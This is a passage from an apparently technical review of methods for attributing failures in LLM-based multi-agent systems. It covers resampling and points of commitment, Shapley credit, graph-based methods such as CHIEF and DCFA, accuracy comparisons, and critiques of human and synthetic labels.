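Looking up the order was harmless, but resampling that step also gives the agent another chance to make the right decision. To correct for this, Shah selects the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision. AgenTracer searches for the earliest step instead, so it would stop at the lookup with probability 0.6.

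The point of commitment can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent has a 1% chance of backing out just before it issues the refund, a few dozen reruns will probably miss this, but several thousand will detect it, and the point of commitment will move to that step. Resampling also can't detect a mistake the agent always makes. If the model obeys the instruction every time, resampling any step has no effect, even though a different decision would have prevented the refund. To find such a mistake, we have to force a different action or switch to another model, and Shah's software can do both.

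Looking at one step at a time also gives misleading results when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tests this with an artificial model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total effect implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling both steps of a failed run reduces the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, so their total effect is 0.91. But resampling the first step and running the rest also resamples the second, so the first step's measured effect is 0.91 too. The second step's is 0.7, so the two measured effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect.

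The Shapley value divides the total correctly. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and we resample the others. Each of the two steps gets

½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The software's estimates from random samples were 0.44 and 0.45. In a real team, however, this calculation sometimes has to change a message while keeping the later reply to it. Such combinations may never occur under the agents' actual policies, as in the bodyguard example, where the poison stayed in the wine after the bodyguard moved the antidote.

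### An average effect and a particular run

Suppose a research agent has to find a company's latest sales figure. It uses an old report with probability 0.4 and a new one with probability 0.6. The new report is on a website that is down half the time. This time, the agent uses the old report, and the team gives the wrong answer.

If we resample the agent's choice and the website's status, the team succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If we force the agent to use the new report, it succeeds with probability 0.5. If the website was up during the actual run, the new report would have given the right answer, so using the old one was a but-for cause of the failure. If the website was down, the choice made no difference. With more reruns, we could estimate the 0.3 more precisely, but we still would not know whether the website was up during the actual run.

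The log might show, for example, that another agent tried the same website a moment later and got an error message. The standard procedure for counterfactuals starts by updating on such evidence, so it would imply that the website was down and that the choice of report did not matter. Resampling discards everything after the resampled step, including the error message, and still gives 0.3. An investigator who notices the message can keep the website down in the reruns.

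A developer can still use the 0.3 to predict how often similar failures would go away if the agent tried again. On Beckers's view of language models, there may be no further fact about which report the agent would have chosen on a second attempt, although there was a fact about whether the website was working.

### Building a causal graph from the log

Rerunning a team of agents takes time and money, and is sometimes impossible. Several methods instead ask a language model to infer from the log how the steps affected each other.

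In February 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced one such method, CHIEF, in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. A language model first divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent saw, thought, did and got back. It then adds arrows to show how information flowed and how an earlier error could have led to a later one. Next, it describes a correct result for each subtask and works backwards to find the subtasks, agents and steps that fall short.

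In the last stage, CHIEF tries to separate causes from symptoms. A step that received good information and produced a bad result is a candidate cause. When the team got stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if the planner kept repeating an instruction despite errors, and to the agent carrying out the plan if the planner's new approaches kept failing. CHIEF ignores errors that the team later corrected.

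With the correct answers available, CHIEF identified the right step in 52.0% of the algorithm-generated logs and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones. Keeping the graph but removing the other two stages lowered these scores to 24.6% and 19.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the language model used the graph.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a similar method. Its graph has an arrow from one step to another only if a language model judges that the first was both necessary and sufficient for the second. This rule leaves out some cases that definitions of actual causation are meant to handle. There is no arrow when two agents each provide half the information needed for a bad decision, because neither half is sufficient, or when either of two errors would have been enough, because neither is necessary.

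The method then estimates the effect of corrections without running the team. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step i, the method combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after it, and a language model predicts the result. Step i gets credit for how much closer its correction brings the predicted result to the right answer. This credit is the step's marginal contribution when corrections are added in a single order, from first step to last, so if two errors must both be fixed, the later one gets all the credit. The estimate also leaves out how the agents would react to the corrections, because the later messages stay the same.

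DCFA's best scores were 53.2% with DeepSeek-R1 on the algorithm-generated logs and 24.1% with GPT-5 on the hand-crafted ones. The table compares the methods when they have access to the correct answers.

| Method | Uses reruns to diagnose a failure? | Right step, algorithm-generated | Right step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | No | 25.5% | 7.0% |
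| AgenTracer | Only to create training data | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| FAMAS | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| CHIEF | No | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| DCFA, best model for each set | No | 53.2% | 24.1% |

FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for actions that tend to occur in failed runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that it uses about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF on the hand-crafted logs. It does well on these long logs, but the correlations it finds may not be causal.

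*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents the newest method and reports higher step-level accuracy than CHIEF on both sets of logs. Small differences mean little, however. There are only 58 hand-crafted logs, and the gap between CHIEF and DCFA on them is three logs. Results for the same method also vary between papers. ECHO, an earlier method, gets 28.1% on these logs in CHIEF's comparison but 13.8–20.7% in DCFA's, which used different language models and a new implementation.

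Methods that rely on a log cannot detect what it doesn't record. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines failures in which the software between a language model and its tools may have changed the model's request. The reference labels attribute 56 of the 102 failures to this software, but a language model that read the logs attributed 97 to the agent's model. Causal Agent Replay can also miss these cases, because the change happens within a single step.

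### Are human labels a sound standard?

All the accuracy figures in the table measure agreement with the three experts. Shen and colleagues tested whether such labels match the point where a run actually went wrong. They used coding agents that had failed to fix real software bugs. From many points in each failed run, they restarted the agent repeatedly and estimated

V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history h_t.

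V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0. The drops add up to the starting value, so they divide the loss among the steps. For a team, we could add up the drops at each agent's steps, but the study covered only single agents.

For 47 failed runs, the researchers compared these curves with 162 labels from four language models. In 66% of cases, the estimated probability of success did not fall at the labelled step. Only 7 labels marked the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the probability still did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the curves raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step labelled by a model slightly lowered it.

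The labels still deserve some weight, for two reasons. First, many of the estimates used only 16 reruns on each side of a step, so they could miss small drops in V. Second, V compares a step with what this agent usually does, while an annotator compares it with what a competent agent would do. If an agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chances of success are already low before it opens the file, so V hardly falls when it makes the mistake. The annotator may still be right that the developer should fix this mistake.

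The more serious problem is that some runs have no decisive step. Shen and colleagues call a failure *erosion* if no single drop accounts for at least half of the loss. About two-thirds of the labels were on such runs, where even a perfect annotator would have to pick a step arbitrarily.

Canale and Soulis avoid labels by scoring a diagnosis on whether it repairs the run. They gave 13 recent language models the logs of 62 failures by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. For each failure, each model chose one step to change and one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest. Its corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the control did, but no difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

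Agreement with other judges predicted these scores poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repairs. Missing the right step by one could also make a large difference. In one run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. One model replaced the email, and all five reruns succeeded, compared with one in five for the control. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its reruns succeeded, compared with three in five for the control.

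A repair can succeed without targeting the original cause, since a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. When the model GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene at the last step of every run, its corrections still raised the success rate by 28 points, compared with 45 when it could choose the step. The score is therefore a good measure of how to rescue a run, but a weaker measure of which agent caused the failure.

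### Testing on artificial failures

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the failures themselves. For Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset, researchers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). They know which step they changed, so each label has a causal basis that an expert's opinion lacks.

Inserted errors can leave clues to where they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning always stops after the inserted error. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of what went wrong. A method that scores well on such data may therefore do worse on real failures. Real failures can also build up over several steps, whereas each of these runs has one inserted error that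 is enough to change the result.

Shah's tests on artificial models show only that the software recovers the right answer when the causal structure is simple and the outcome probabilities are known. Any useful method must pass this check, but passing it does not show that the software finds the right step in a long conversation between real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah gives no figures for how closely the replays match the original runs.

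Labels from replays can have their own bias when an agent fails by leaving something out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses replays to find the first action after which the correct actions can no longer complete the task. If the agent's only mistake is omitting a necessary action, there is no such step, so the label goes to the point where the agent gave up. That point is usually at or near the end, so a rule that always picks the last step scores well on these failures.
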